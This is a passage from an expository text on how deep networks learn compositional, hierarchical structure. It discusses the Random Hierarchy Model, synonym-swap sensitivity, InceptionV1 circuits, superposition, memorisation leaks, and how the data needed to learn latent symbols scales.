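1. The researchers choose a number of class labels and L vocabularies of symbols, one for each level. The network will receive only level-1 symbols. The symbols at higher levels are latent variables, which help to generate the data but do not appear in it.
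2. For every class label, they draw m groups of s symbols from level L. Each of these groups can stand for the class.
3. For every level-L symbol, they draw m groups of s symbols from the level below, and they continue in this way down to level 1. Groups that stand for the same symbol are synonyms.
4. They allow no ambiguity: a group never stands for two different symbols.

The rules are drawn at random and then stay fixed. Generating an example starts with a class label and repeatedly replaces each symbol with one of its m groups, chosen at random. After L rounds, this gives a string of sᴸ level-1 symbols. The network's task is to predict the class from this string.

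A small instance has two classes, two levels, groups of two symbols, and two synonyms for everything. The level-2 symbols are P, Q and R, and the level-1 symbols are a, b and c.

| Symbol | Groups that can stand for it |
|---|---|
| Class 1 | PQ, QR |
| Class 2 | PR, QQ |
| P | ab, ca |
| Q | bb, ac |
| R | ba, cc |

The string caac splits into the pairs ca and ac. The first pair appears only in the row for P and the second only in the row for Q, so the string is PQ at level 2 and belongs to class 1. Swapping both pairs for their synonyms gives abbb, which is still PQ. Replacing PQ with QR at level 2 also keeps the class, and one resulting string, acba, shares no pair with caac in the same position. But changing a single letter can change the class, as in cacc, which is PR and belongs to class 2.

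The ban on ambiguity makes this parse easy. If ab could stand for either P or Q, a reader would have to check the rest of the string to decide which was meant, as people do with the English word "bank".

No sum of scores for the two pairs can separate the classes here. PQ and QR together contain the same symbols in the same positions as PR and QQ, so the two sets have equal total scores, as with matching and non-matching halves. I chose the rules to have this property; random rules usually make some pairs more common in one class than in the other.

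Each class contains 2 · 2 · 2 = 8 strings, with one factor for the choice at the top and one for each of the two choices below. In general, a class contains m to the power (d − 1)/(s − 1) strings, where d = sᴸ is their length. In one experiment, Cagnetta and colleagues used three levels, groups of two, eight classes, eight symbols per level and eight synonyms per symbol. This gives 8⁸ strings in total, or about 16.8 million, from only 192 rules. A network that composed would need only the rules, rather than a stored template for every string.

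### Measuring interchangeability

Because the synonyms are known, researchers can swap them and measure how much each layer of a trained network changes. Cagnetta and colleagues call this measure synonymic sensitivity. For layer k and swaps at level l it is

Sₖₗ = ⟨‖fₖ(x) − fₖ(swapₗ(x))‖²⟩ / ⟨‖fₖ(x) − fₖ(y)‖²⟩

where fₖ(x) is the list of activations in layer k for the string x, swapₗ replaces every level-l group in the string with a randomly chosen synonym, and y is another string drawn from the data. The angle brackets stand for averages over strings and swaps. The denominator makes layers comparable, since some have larger activations than others.

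A value of 0 means that the swap leaves the layer's activations unchanged. A value of 1 means that the swap changes them as much, on average, as replacing the whole string with an unrelated one. The ratio can exceed 1. Suppose a layer for the tiny instance holds just the two level-2 symbols, with one unit for each symbol in each position. Swapping ab for ca has no effect on this layer, so its sensitivity to level-1 swaps is 0. Swapping PQ for QR changes the symbol in both positions, whereas two randomly drawn strings differ in each position only half the time, so its sensitivity to level-2 swaps is 2. A layer that held only the class would have a sensitivity of 0 to both kinds of swap.

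Low sensitivity in the last layer is therefore not evidence of composition, because any network that classifies correctly must reach it, even one that has memorized every string. The order in which the sensitivities disappear distinguishes composition from memorization. Cagnetta and colleagues trained convolutional networks with L + 1 layers and found that sensitivity to level-l swaps disappeared from layer l + 1 onwards. With three levels, the network became insensitive to swaps of level-1 groups in its second layer, level-2 groups in its third and level-3 groups in its fourth. Its layers thus discarded the choice of synonym one level at a time, as in bottom-up parsing.

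The extra layer is needed because a single weighted sum usually cannot treat synonyms alike without losing distinctions between symbols. In the tiny instance, any weighted sum of the letters that gives the two versions of each symbol (P, Q and R) the same score also gives Q and R the same score. The class depends on the difference between Q and R, so a network needs at least one nonlinear step to merge the synonyms while keeping the symbols apart.

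These results provide good evidence for composition in this setting. The second layer no longer preserves differences between synonymous groups, but it does preserve higher-level ones. If each layer receives only the output of the layer below, later layers have to compute the class from what remains. Across networks trained on different numbers of examples, test error fell as the sensitivities did, so the more invariant networks also did better at the task. Fully connected networks with more layers than the hierarchy has levels learned the task too, so learning it did not require windows that matched the groups.

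Real data are much less tidy than the data in this experiment, where the groups all have the same size, every synonym is equally common, and the rules have no exceptions. The networks also received the class label of every training string. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce composition when the data have this structure, but whether networks trained on photographs do the same has to be tested.

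### Wheels, curves and dog heads

The best-known attempt to answer this question began with InceptionV1, an older convolutional network trained to classify ImageNet images. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied sets of features and the weights that connect them, which it called circuits. It described a unit in one of the middle-to-late layers that responds to cars. The unit's strongest inputs include units in earlier layers that respond to car windows and wheels.

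Because a kernel has a separate weight for each relative position, it records where each part should be as well as which parts make up the whole. In the car unit, the weights from the window detector are higher at the top of the kernel, and those from the wheel detector are higher at the bottom. Someone who knows what the earlier units respond to can read this arrangement from the weights.

Olah and colleagues made the most thorough case for curve detectors. These units respond to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each is tuned to a particular orientation. Their input comes mostly from simpler detectors for lines and short curves in earlier layers. When an early curve detector and a later one are tuned to the same orientation, the positive weights between them trace out a curve. At each point along it, activity in the early unit is evidence for a piece of curve running in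 the right direction. Early detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights at the same points. A later unit with a different orientation has the same pattern of weights, rotated to match.

If this description is right, a person should be able to build a curve detector from it. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set all the weights of a small network by hand and compared its units with those of InceptionV1 on artificial curves. The responses were approximately the same across a range of radii and orientations, which shows that the described mechanism is sufficient to produce them. This is stronger evidence than a plausible reading of the weights, because a detector built from a description that omitted something essential would have behaved differently. InceptionV1 also has many smaller weights whose role Olah and colleagues did not understand.

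Another circuit in InceptionV1 detects dog heads through separate pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right, although a network could detect them by responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. Some units in these pathways respond to a head joined to a neck only if the head is on the correct side. The two pathways inhibit each other over several layers, and later units respond to heads facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases". It would also solve the problem of the matching halves, with one unit for AA, another for BB, and a third that responds to either.

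The left-facing and right-facing heads are synonyms in the sense used here, because the later units respond to either one as a dog's head. But the researchers based this account mainly on the weights and had not yet tested it by editing them. They also noted that some information about the parts reaches the later units by more direct routes.

These circuits are consistent with the finding that networks trained on ImageNet rely heavily on local evidence. One unit can detect a car by combining windows and wheels while the network still classifies many photographs by texture, because the final answer depends on many units. The car unit also covers only part of the image, and its weights show what it computes from its inputs but not how much the answer depends on it. Olah and colleagues remark that researchers lack clear language for distinguishing an object detector from a texture detector that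 correlates with an object.

### Units that respond to several things

Reading a circuit this way requires knowing what each unit responds to. But InceptionV1 also contains polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated things. One responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues found no shared property that would explain this, and the unit seems to serve several purposes. When two units with five meanings each are connected, a single weight stands for 25 possible relations, and the weight alone does not show which of them the network needs.

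The car circuit shows this difficulty. The network has a fairly clean car unit, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several units that mostly respond to dogs. Someone who read the weights naively would conclude that cars are parts of dogs. Olah and colleagues call this arrangement superposition and suggest that it saves units. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can distinguish them by the overall pattern of activity.

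A layer can represent more features than it has units by using directions that are almost perpendicular. A layer with n units has only n directions at right angles to each other, but Bereska and Gavves explain that the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Features in these directions interfere slightly with each other, which does less harm when few of them are active at once. Bereska and Gavves also point out that a unit can be polysemantic without superposition, because the features may be perpendicular to each other but tilted relative to the units, or because noise during training may have spread a feature over several units.

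More recent work therefore traces directions instead of single units. In *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) treat all the activations at one location in a layer as a vector. They extract recurring directions from many such vectors by clustering or with a sparse autoencoder, a model that represents activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each direction is a candidate concept, but neither method names it.

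To find out what a concept refers to, they trace it back to the pixels that produced it in a given image. In a convolutional network, the vector v at one location is the sum of contributions cᵢ from locations in the layer below. Kim and colleagues give each location the share

μᵢ = ⟨cᵢ, v⟩ / ‖v‖²

so a contribution that points in the same direction as v and is half as long has a share of one half. The shares add up to one. Repeating the calculation layer by layer yields a map of the responsible pixels. For vision transformers, where attention mixes information from distant patches, they use another method to the same end. Such a map matters more there, because a concept that is active at one patch may depend on pixels somewhere else entirely.

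They then connected the concepts into a graph whose edges measure how much a concept in one layer influences a concept in a later layer. They chose the measure by comparing several candidates in a test that inserts and deletes concepts between layers. The most faithful was Integrated Gradients, which adds up the later concept's sensitivity to the earlier one as the earlier one moves from a reference value to its actual value. They applied the framework to two convolutional networks and to vision transformers, and the images they studied included some that the networks misclassified.

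The graph provides evidence about whether the network computes one feature from another, without assigning every unit a single meaning. But an edge alone does not show that one feature is part of another. Water, for example, may influence a network's concept of a boat without being part of a boat. The strength of an edge also does not show that two kinds of wheel are interchangeable. Showing that would require swap experiments like those on the artificial strings, with a reliable list of what counts as the same part.

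### Any two of three parts

Suppose that a unit receives input from detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels, and becomes active when at least two of them are. The unit meets the definition of a whole built from interchangeable parts, even though no particular part is necessary. The network has features for the parts and computes the unit's activation from them, and if the wheel detector responds the same way to spoked and solid wheels, so does the unit.

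The pairs window and body, window and wheel, and body and wheel can replace one another because they all stand for "car", just as PQ and QR both stand for class 1. But a wheel cannot always replace a window. In a picture with one of each, replacing the window with a second wheel leaves only one kind of part, and the unit stops responding.

The unit also shows that a network can compose parts without computing a larger-scale feature. It is exactly equivalent to giving one point for each part and responding when the total exceeds 1.5, so relative to these parts it is a sum of local evidence. It would respond to a window and a wheel lying separately in a scrapyard. A claim that a network "builds objects from parts" may thus be true even if the network ignores how the parts fit together. Conversely, a network that has stored the four images of matching and non-matching halves computes a feature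 that no sum reproduces, but without composition.

### A table of every combination

The opposite case is a lookup table with an entry for every combination in the training set. For the tiny instance, 16 entries are enough to classify every possible string correctly. The table does not compose, because it has no features for P, Q or R, but no test of its answers could reveal this if it has all 16 entries. A researcher would have to examine the table's internals, or withhold some strings from training and find that it has no answer for them.

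Trained networks are rarely pure tables, and Lippl and Stachenfeld show how storage and combination can mix. They analyse kernel models, in which the internal features are fixed and training adjusts only a final weighted sum. Some very wide networks behave approximately like this. The input already comes separated into components, such as colour and shape. For two components z₁ and z₂, the output of such a model takes the form

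f(z₁, z₂) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂)

The last term is a lookup table for pairs. Training fills in the entries for pairs in the training set and leaves the others at zero, so on a new pair the model can only add up a value for each component.

This has an awkward consequence even if adding is the right thing to do. Suppose that each item has a hidden value and the task is to report the sum of two values. During training, the model explains part of each answer with the component terms and part with the table. On a new pair the table's part is missing. For a family of such tasks in which the values average zero, Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that the output is the correct sum multiplied by

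p·q / (1 + (p − 2)·q)

Here p is the number of special items that the training set pairs with every other item, and q measures how strongly the model's features represent each component on its own, with a maximum of one half. If q is 0.4 and p is 1, the factor is two thirds, and the model outputs about 4.7 instead of 7 for a new pair with values 3 and 4. If p is 3, it outputs 6. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this compression a memorisation leak. They also found it, with some deviations from the theory, in convolutional networks that added handwritten digits, and in residual networks and vision transformers that added values assigned to photographs.

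These kernel models cannot solve some other tasks at all. In one, the items A, B and C are equivalent, and so are D, E and F. The model learns from examples that A matches B and that B matches C, and should infer that A matches C. For a new pair, it can only add a value for each item, f₁(A) + f₂(C). This sum cannot represent whether the two items match, so the model cannot treat equivalent items as synonyms. Networks that adjust their internal features during training can solve this task. Lippl and Stachenfeld attribute this to the low-dimensional representations that such networks tend to learn.

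Composition can be a matter of degree. A network may apply a general rule to every pair of parts and add a stored correction for familiar pairs. The correction can be detected by comparing accuracy on familiar pairs with accuracy on new pairs of the same parts, since accuracy on familiar pairs alone does not reveal it.

### When scale brings compositional generalisation

Researchers have long disagreed about whether ordinary networks can generalise to new combinations, or whether designers need to build compositional structure into them. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) found in controlled experiments that increasing network size favoured generalisation over memorising a table of combinations, even though larger networks can store more combinations.

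They began with M modules, each a matrix of weights Θₖ. A task combines up to K of them:

task(x) = Ω · ReLU(Σ zₖ Θₖ x)

where zₖ is the strength of module k, Ω is a matrix shared by all tasks, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Because the modules combine before this nonlinear step, one cannot in general compute each module's output separately and add the results. Choosing three of 16 modules already gives 560 combinations, even before counting the different strengths. An ordinary fully connected network received x and a description of the task, trained on some combinations, and then had to perform others.

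Networks did better on the new combinations when they were trained on more tasks and, given enough training tasks, when they were larger. The number of training tasks needed for an R² above 0.95 grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. How a task was described made little difference for large enough networks. With 16 modules and three components, R² on new combinations was between 0.95 and 1.00 for six kinds of description, including verbal instructions and examples of the task's inputs and outputs.

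A theorem in the same paper suggests why larger networks need not become larger lookup tables. For a fixed accuracy, a network can approximate all tasks of this kind with a number of neurons proportional to M, while the number of combinations grows roughly as M to the power K. As M increases, the general solution therefore needs fewer and fewer neurons relative to the number of combinations a table would have to store. But the theorem shows only that such a network exists, and Redhardt and colleagues leave open under what conditions training is guaranteed to find it.

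Scale did not help when the training tasks covered the modules badly. A network cannot learn a module that never appears in training. Performance also suffered when the modules fell into separate groups that never occurred together. Several different sets of modules can then produce exactly the same training data, so more examples of the same kind cannot show which set is correct. A few very common modules did no harm, but a few rare ones noticeably reduced performance. Redhardt and colleagues suggest that a network can memorise the few tasks in which a rare module appears.

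This fits the results of Lippl and Stachenfeld, who also varied which combinations were missing. In one of their tasks, a context symbol determined which of two features mattered. When the training set lacked a large block of feature combinations, the context alone predicted the answer in two thirds of the training examples. Deep networks relied on this shortcut and did worse than chance on the missing block, but they did better than chance when fewer combinations were missing. The total amount of data matters less here than whether the missing combinations create a shortcut.

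Redhardt and colleagues also found that when their networks generalised, a linear probe could recover the modules and their strengths from the activations, even if it could not recover them from the task description. Among networks that received the strengths directly as input, those that failed to generalise had lost this information in their deeper layers. Four image generators showed a similar but weaker pattern on prompts such as a panda with melons for eyes and a Hawaiian shirt. The easier it was to recover the requested elements from a generator's activations, the more often it drew them all, with R² between 0.49 and 0.76 across groups of prompts. These results are evidence that the networks had features for the parts, but they do not establish that the networks computed the whole from those features or that different versions of a part were interchangeable.

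Researchers still dispute how far the scaling result extends beyond artificial tasks. Redhardt and colleagues cite several studies in which large models did worse on new combinations than on familiar ones, and the gap did not close with scale. They also note that image generators do worse as a prompt combines more concepts. Poor coverage could explain such failures, since many parts are rare in large collections of text and images, and many combinations never occur. But nobody knows the full list of parts in natural data, so researchers cannot yet measure coverage and test this explanation directly. The network's design also matters, since transformers needed fewer training combinations than fully connected networks to reach the same performance in the artificial tasks.

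## How local statistics can teach a network larger structures

Networks that train on strings from the Random Hierarchy Model learn to treat synonyms alike, although nobody tells them which groups are synonyms. They have to get this information from the statistics of the examples. Cagnetta and colleagues explain how this could happen. Their argument has four premises:

1. Groups of letters that stand for the same latent variable have the same correlations with the class label or, if there are no labels, with distant tokens.
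2. With enough examples, these correlations rise above sampling noise, the random fluctuations in any finite set of examples.
3. Gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps that lower the loss, gives inputs with equal correlations the same internal representation.
4. The merged groups then serve as the elements of the next level, where the process repeats.

The small grammar from the previous section illustrates this after one change. P stands for ab or ca, Q for bb or ac, and R for ba or cc. Class 1 still produces PQ or QR, but class 2 now produces PR or RQ instead of PR or QQ. Someone who doesn't know these rules can count how often each pair of letters begins a string of each class. Strings that begin with ab or ca belong to class 1 half the time, those that begin with bb or ac always do, and those that begin with ba or cc never do. These frequencies divide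 the six pairs into three groups, which are P, Q and R. Replacing each pair with its group turns four letters into two symbols, and counting how often each combination of symbols occurs in each class then shows which class it belongs to.

Synonyms have equal counts because the choice between ab and ca depends only on P. This equality also requires the ban on ambiguity. If ab could also stand for Q, its counts would mix those for P and Q and match neither group of synonyms.

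### How many examples the counting takes

Suppose there are n_c classes, L levels, v symbols at each level and m synonyms for each symbol. If a pair of letters carried no information about the class, a fraction 1/n_c of the strings containing it would belong to each class. Random rules make the true fractions deviate from this. From a given class, mᴸ equally likely sequences of choices lead to the mv possible pairs at a given position. Each pair therefore receives mᴸ/(mv) of them on average, and the number varies between pairs by roughly its square root. The relative size of the signal is

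signal ≈ √(mv / mᴸ)

In a training set of P examples, a particular pair occurs together with a particular class about P/(n_c·m·v) times. This count also fluctuates by about its square root, so

noise ≈ √(n_c·m·v / P)

The two are equal when P = n_c·mᴸ.

For a grammar with three levels, eight classes, eight symbols per level, eight synonyms and groups of two symbols, this gives 8 · 8³ = 4,096 examples. There are 64 possible pairs, so each occurs about 64 times at a given position, or about eight times with each class. Chance typically changes a count of eight by about 2.8, or 35%, which is about the size of the true differences between pairs. With far fewer examples, chance variation would hide those differences. Yet the grammar allows 8⁸ = 16,777,216 strings, so a network needs only about one in every 4,096 of them.

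In experiments, Cagnetta and colleagues defined P* as the smallest training set that brought the error below a tenth of the error from random guessing. For convolutional networks with L + 1 layers, P* closely followed n_c·mᴸ and did not depend on v. The networks' second layer also became insensitive to synonym swaps at this training set size. The derivation assumes large m, so 4,096 is only an estimate of the threshold.

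The number of examples needed grows much more slowly than the number of possible strings. A fourth level would double the string length to 16 letters and raise the estimate to 32,768 examples, while the number of possible strings would rise to about 280 trillion.

Two-layer networks did not have this advantage. In tests on four-letter strings, the number of examples they needed grew in proportion to the number of possible strings, so they had to train on a sizeable share of them. Deep networks also needed exponentially many examples in the lazy regime, where internal features barely change during training, even if their architecture matched the grammar. Depth gives a network layers in which to represent the intermediate symbols, but its features must also be able to change for it to learn to represent synonyms the same way.

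Cagnetta and colleagues apply the formula to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Assuming three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms, they estimate that a network needs roughly 1,000 to 30,000 examples, which is comparable to what modern networks need in practice. The agreement is only weak support for the theory, because nobody has measured the number of levels or synonyms in photographs and the estimate spans a wide range.

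### From equal counts to equal activations

The third premise says that ordinary training turns equal counts into equal activations. Cagnetta and colleagues prove a simple case of it. They consider a network with one hidden layer that receives only the first pair of each string. Every possible pair has its own input, and every hidden unit initially responds to all pairs equally. After one step of gradient descent, the response of unit h to pair μ has changed in proportion to

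Δₕ(μ) = Σ aₕ,α · [N(μ, α) − N(μ)/n_c] / P

where the sum runs over the classes α, N(μ, α) counts the examples with pair μ and class α, N(μ) counts all examples with pair μ, and aₕ,α is a fixed random weight from the unit to the output for class α. The bracket measures how much more often the pair occurs with that class than it would by chance. Two pairs with the same counts change by the same amount, so the unit still responds to them equally. Synonyms have slightly different counts in a finite training set, but the differences shrink as the set grows.

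The proof covers one step of training on one pair. It also gives each pair its own input, so the network does not have to recognise the pair from two letters. No comparable proof exists for a deep network that trains for many steps.

The evidence for the fourth premise comes from experiments. The layers of trained networks discard synonyms in the order the argument predicts, but they acquire this ability at all levels at about the same training-set size. This makes sense if the lowest level is the hardest to learn. More random choices lie between the class and a pair of letters than between the class and a higher-level symbol, so pairs of letters correlate most weakly with the class. A training set large enough to reveal the first groups is therefore large enough to reveal the later ones.

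Counting can also require fewer examples than the networks seem to need. A clustering algorithm that compares each pair's correlations with all classes at once needs only about √n_c · mᴸ examples, or roughly 1,450 in the worked case. Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether standard training can succeed with that few.

### Rules that leave no correlation to find

In the original version of the small grammar, class 2 produces PR or QQ. P and Q begin strings of both classes equally often, and Q and R end them equally often. Every pair of letters, in either position, therefore appears in a class 1 string exactly half the time. Synonyms still have equal correlations, but so do pairs that are not synonyms, so counting cannot distinguish synonyms from other pairs.

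The best-known problem of this type is parity, the task of determining whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. Knowing all the digits but one gives no information about the answer. The matching-halves problem is the two-digit version, with A as 0 and B as 1. A network can memorise its four images, but memorisation quickly becomes impractical as strings get longer.

Cagnetta and colleagues built larger grammars of this kind by removing the correlations with the class at every level, then trained deep convolutional networks on the strings. The error stayed close to chance even when the training set contained more than 90% of all possible strings, particularly if there were more than two symbols per level. These grammars are as hierarchical as the others, so a hierarchy does not make a task learnable unless its parts also correlate with the label.

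The later papers do not overcome this obstacle. In *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026) take it to show that typical rules are learnable while worst-case rules are not. Randomly drawn rules are rarely so perfectly balanced that they leave no correlations. The explanation can apply to natural data only if the rules behind the data also leave correlations, which researchers can check by measurement.

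### Learning from the next token

Text and proteins usually come without class labels. *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (Cagnetta and Wyart, 2024) extends the argument to a network that predicts the last token of a string from all the earlier ones, so that the last token takes the place of the label.

This works only if the rules exclude some combinations of symbols. In the worked example, all 8⁸ strings are possible and equally common. A network can learn the classes from labelled strings, but without labels there is nothing to learn, because no letter helps to predict another. A grammar with 32 symbols and eight synonyms for each does exclude combinations, since it uses only 256 of the 1,024 possible pairs.

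Two tokens are correlated because they descend from a common symbol. The correlation weakens with each additional level between them and that symbol. If their lowest common ancestor is ℓ levels up, the typical correlation is

C_ℓ ≈ √[(1 − f) / (v³ · m^(2ℓ−1))]

where f = m/v^(s−1) is the fraction of possible groups that the grammar uses and s is the size of a group. Sampling noise has a size of about 1/(v√P). Setting the two equal gives the number of examples needed to detect correlations across ℓ levels:

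P_ℓ = v · m^(2ℓ−1) / (1 − f)

A training set with between P_ℓ and P_ℓ₊₁ examples therefore reveals correlations only within the last t* = s^ℓ − 1 tokens before the one to be predicted. Cagnetta and Wyart call t* the effective context window. The network may receive a longer context, but the training set is too small to reveal correlations with more distant tokens.

The table applies their formulas to strings of eight letters, with 32 symbols per level, eight synonyms and groups of two. The third column gives the average number of last letters compatible with the effective context. Its natural logarithm, in the fourth column, is an upper bound on the loss of a model that makes the best use of that context.

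| Examples needed | Effective context t* | Possible last letters, on average | Upper bound on loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 letters | 32 | 3.47 |
| about 340 | 1 letter | 8.7 | 2.17 |
| about 22,000 | 3 letters | 3.1 | 1.13 |
| about 1.4 million | 7 letters | 1.7 | 0.54 |

Each longer context thus lowers the loss by a step. Three-layer transformers showed these steps at roughly the predicted training-set sizes. When Cagnetta and Wyart shortened the input window, the loss stopped falling at the step that matched the window.

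A network could in principle use a longer context without learning latent variables, by storing how often each last letter follows every possible sequence, but the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. A network that has learned the latent variables can predict the eighth letter from only the seventh letter, the symbol above letters five and six, and the symbol above letters one to four. Pairs at positions five and six that have the same correlations with the last letter stand for the same symbol, so the network can find the groups as it does in classification.

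To check whether networks do this, Cagnetta and Wyart changed part of each input by either replacing a latent symbol with a random one or keeping the symbol and redrawing the rule that expands it. In convolutional networks trained on more than about P_ℓ examples, the relevant deeper activations still responded when a symbol at level ℓ was replaced, but hardly responded when only its rule was redrawn. This difference appeared at the same training-set sizes as the steps in the loss. It is better evidence for latent variables than the loss alone, because a table of long sequences would not be expected to produce similar responses to two versions of the same symbol.

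### Shakespeare and Wikipedia

Cagnetta and Wyart conjectured that real text also has an effective context, t*, that grows with the number of training examples, P. They tested this on lines from Shakespeare's plays and on English Wikipedia articles, using single characters as tokens. In the Shakespeare text, correlations fell with distance t roughly as t^(−1.4). Sampling noise falls as P^(−1/2), so t* should grow as P^(1/2.8). Doubling the effective context would then take about seven times as many examples.

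Cagnetta and Wyart trained transformers with input windows of different lengths. For each window, more data lowered the loss up to a point and then stopped helping. According to the conjecture, the amount of data at which this happens should grow as t^2.8, where t is the window length. When they rescaled the loss curves using this exponent, the curves for different windows lined up. The results on Wikipedia articles also supported the conjecture.

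This was a real test because the exponent came from correlations in the text, not from the networks' performance. But it only concerns how far back useful information reaches, and a network that used more distant characters without representing words or phrases might produce similar curves. The swap test that showed whether networks represented larger structures in artificial strings needs a known list of synonyms, which Cagnetta and Wyart did not have for Shakespeare.

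### Why convolutional networks need fewer examples

Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* that a deep network's architecture changes how quickly the data requirement grows, which the argument so far has not taken into account.

The grammar's rules are the same at every position in the string, so a learner could discover the groups from the pair nearest to the last token, where correlations are strongest, and apply them everywhere. It could then correlate the last token directly with distant latent symbols, which takes less data than correlating it with distant letters. A convolutional network can do this easily because it uses the same kernel at every position, but a transformer has to learn from the data that the rules are the same everywhere.

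To infer the latent variables up to ℓ levels above the letters, the predicted number of examples is

v · m^(2ℓ+1) / (1 − f) for transformers, and v · m^(ℓ+2) / (1 − f) for convolutional networks.

For a grammar with 16 symbols, four synonyms and groups of two, the transformer and the convolutional network both need about 1,400 examples to learn the first level. For the third level, the transformer needs about 350,000 and the convolutional network about 22,000. The theory also predicts that, for this grammar, halving the loss's remaining excess over its minimum takes a transformer four times as much data and a convolutional network twice as much.

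The measured loss curves agreed with these predictions for several grammars. Because the transformers and convolutional networks had used different versions of gradient descent, Cagnetta and colleagues also trained a transformer with the version used for the convolutional networks. It learned later than the other transformers, but its loss fell at the same rate.

To separate locality from weight sharing, they tested locally connected networks, whose small windows do not share weights. These networks matched the convolutional ones for the first two steps of the loss. After that, their loss curve had the same shape as the transformer's, apart from a constant factor in training time. The convolutional networks' later advantage thus comes mainly from weight sharing.

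It also depends on the kernels fitting the data. In these experiments, the kernels covered exactly one group at a time and the groups never shifted position, whereas phrases in real sentences vary in length and can begin anywhere.

### Sentences with more than one parse

Parley and colleagues remove this restriction by letting each symbol produce either two or three symbols. With three levels, a string can have from 8 to 27 letters, and a network must work out which letters belong together. The same stretch of letters can also have several parses. If one rule produces abc and another produces ab, abc may be a single group or a group of two followed by the start of the next. English readers face a similar problem with "the complex houses", where "houses" can be a noun or a verb.

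Parley and colleagues propose an algorithm that learns the rules from strings and their classes:

1. For each combination of two adjacent letters, it measures the correlation with the class, averaged over all positions. Some of these pairs cross the boundary between two groups or form part of a group of three. With a large vocabulary, their contribution is small compared with that of true pairs, so the true pairs stand out.
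2. It groups the true pairs that have the same pattern of correlations across classes.
3. It does the same for groups of three, after subtracting the correlations that come from pairs inside them.
4. It marks every stretch of letters that the inferred rules could have produced, treats these candidates as the symbols of the next level, and repeats the process.

Some of the candidates are false, but Parley and colleagues prove that their effect on the correlations becomes negligible as the vocabulary grows. In this limit, and given exact correlations, the algorithm recovers the rules. They also calculate how many examples are needed to estimate the correlations well enough:

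P* ≈ (2/p₂²)^(L−1) · v · m₃ · m₂^(L−1)

Here m₂ and m₃ are the numbers of two-symbol and three-symbol rules for each symbol, and p₂ is the probability that a symbol expands into two.

The researchers conjectured that deep networks need the same number of examples, and tested this by experiment. If a grammar has three levels and uses a quarter of all possible pairs and triples, the formula grows as v⁵, so doubling the vocabulary should require 32 times as many examples. When the researchers rescaled the learning curves of convolutional networks by this factor, the curves for different vocabularies coincided. In highly ambiguous grammars, where even a perfect parser cannot always determine the class, the networks' loss approached the lowest possible value. Transformers also followed the predicted growth in a less ambiguous setting, but with three levels they needed far more examples than a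 network whose architecture reflected the two possible group sizes.

These results answer much of the objection that the theory assumes unambiguous rules. The algorithm can use correlations with the class to find the right groups even when a stretch of letters has several parses. But each complete pair or triple still belongs to only one symbol, so the theory excludes groups that could stand for either of two symbols, like words with two meanings.

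Other restrictions remain. Every branch of the tree has the same number of levels, whereas clauses in a natural sentence can be nested to different depths. The analysis covers only classification, although Parley and colleagues expect a similar argument to work for next-token prediction. They also do not know how convolutional networks track which latent symbols are adjacent when the groups vary in length.

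### Whether natural data come from trees

All of these results concern data that researchers generated from trees. Cagnetta and Wyart acknowledge that the type of grammar they use describes most, but not all, natural-language syntax. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are optimistic that such a theory is emerging but concede that data distributions "have defied simple characterization".

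Correlations between tokens in text decline slowly with distance, which is some evidence for a hierarchy. If each token depended only on the one before it, correlations would fall exponentially with distance. In the Shakespeare text they fell as a power of distance, as they do in tree-like grammars. This counts against the simple model in which each token depends only on the previous one, but it doesn't show that text comes from a tree.

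A network doesn't necessarily learn a tree just because one fits the data. Cagnetta and Wyart cite experiments in which the training data fit both a hierarchical grammar and a non-hierarchical rule. Neither transformers nor recurrent networks, which process a sequence one token at a time, consistently learned the grammar rather than the rule.

Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, look for signs of latent variables that researchers can measure without knowing the true structure. A variable high in the tree affects a long stretch of tokens, so a network that represents it should keep doing so over many positions. The activations at those positions should then resemble one another. To measure this, they use the autocorrelation of a layer,

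c(τ) = the average of φ(T − τ) · φ(T)

where φ(T) is the list of activations at position T, shifted and rescaled to have zero mean and unit average squared length, and τ is the distance between the two positions.

The researchers first trained a five-layer transformer on 32-token strings from a five-level Random Hierarchy Model. Because they knew the tree behind every string, they could estimate how much each of its 63 symbols contributed to the activations. In the first layer, the activations at the second token represented the symbol above the first two tokens. In the second layer, the activations at the fourth token represented the symbol above the first four, and in the third layer, the activations at the eighth token represented the symbol above the first eight. The third and fourth layers were less orderly, with some symbols appearing earlier or lasting longer than expected.

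The autocorrelation fell in steps at the distances where symbols stopped applying. In the fourth layer, the persistence of three latent symbols accounted for 55% to 95% of the autocorrelation, depending on the distance. During training, the steps appeared one by one as the network learned the corresponding levels. This result supports the fourth premise in a transformer that predicts tokens, but it comes from one grammar and one training run.

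Cagnetta and Acevedo then studied five pretrained language models. The true latent variables are unknown in this setting, so they used features from sparse autoencoders as substitutes. Features in deeper layers generally stayed active for longer runs of tokens, and layers with more persistent features had larger autocorrelations. The increase with depth largely disappeared when they shuffled the positions within each text, so it did not simply reflect how often the features were active. Removing one persistent feature from the activations lowered the autocorrelation by 3% to 13%, while removing a feature that was active only briefly lowered it by less than 1%.

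If deeper layers represented larger units of text, we would expect their features to persist. A topic that lasts for several sentences would also produce a persistent feature, even in text with no nested structure.

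## What "emergence" means, tested on a network with only local rules

Networks learned the latent symbols of the Random Hierarchy Model from its strings. Nobody had labelled those symbols, so a researcher might well call them emergent. But "emergent" has at least three senses, and evidence for one often isn't evidence for the others.

In one sense, a structure is emergent if nobody labelled it in the training data or designed it into the network. The contacts in the protein model are an example, because that network was trained only to fill in hidden amino acids.

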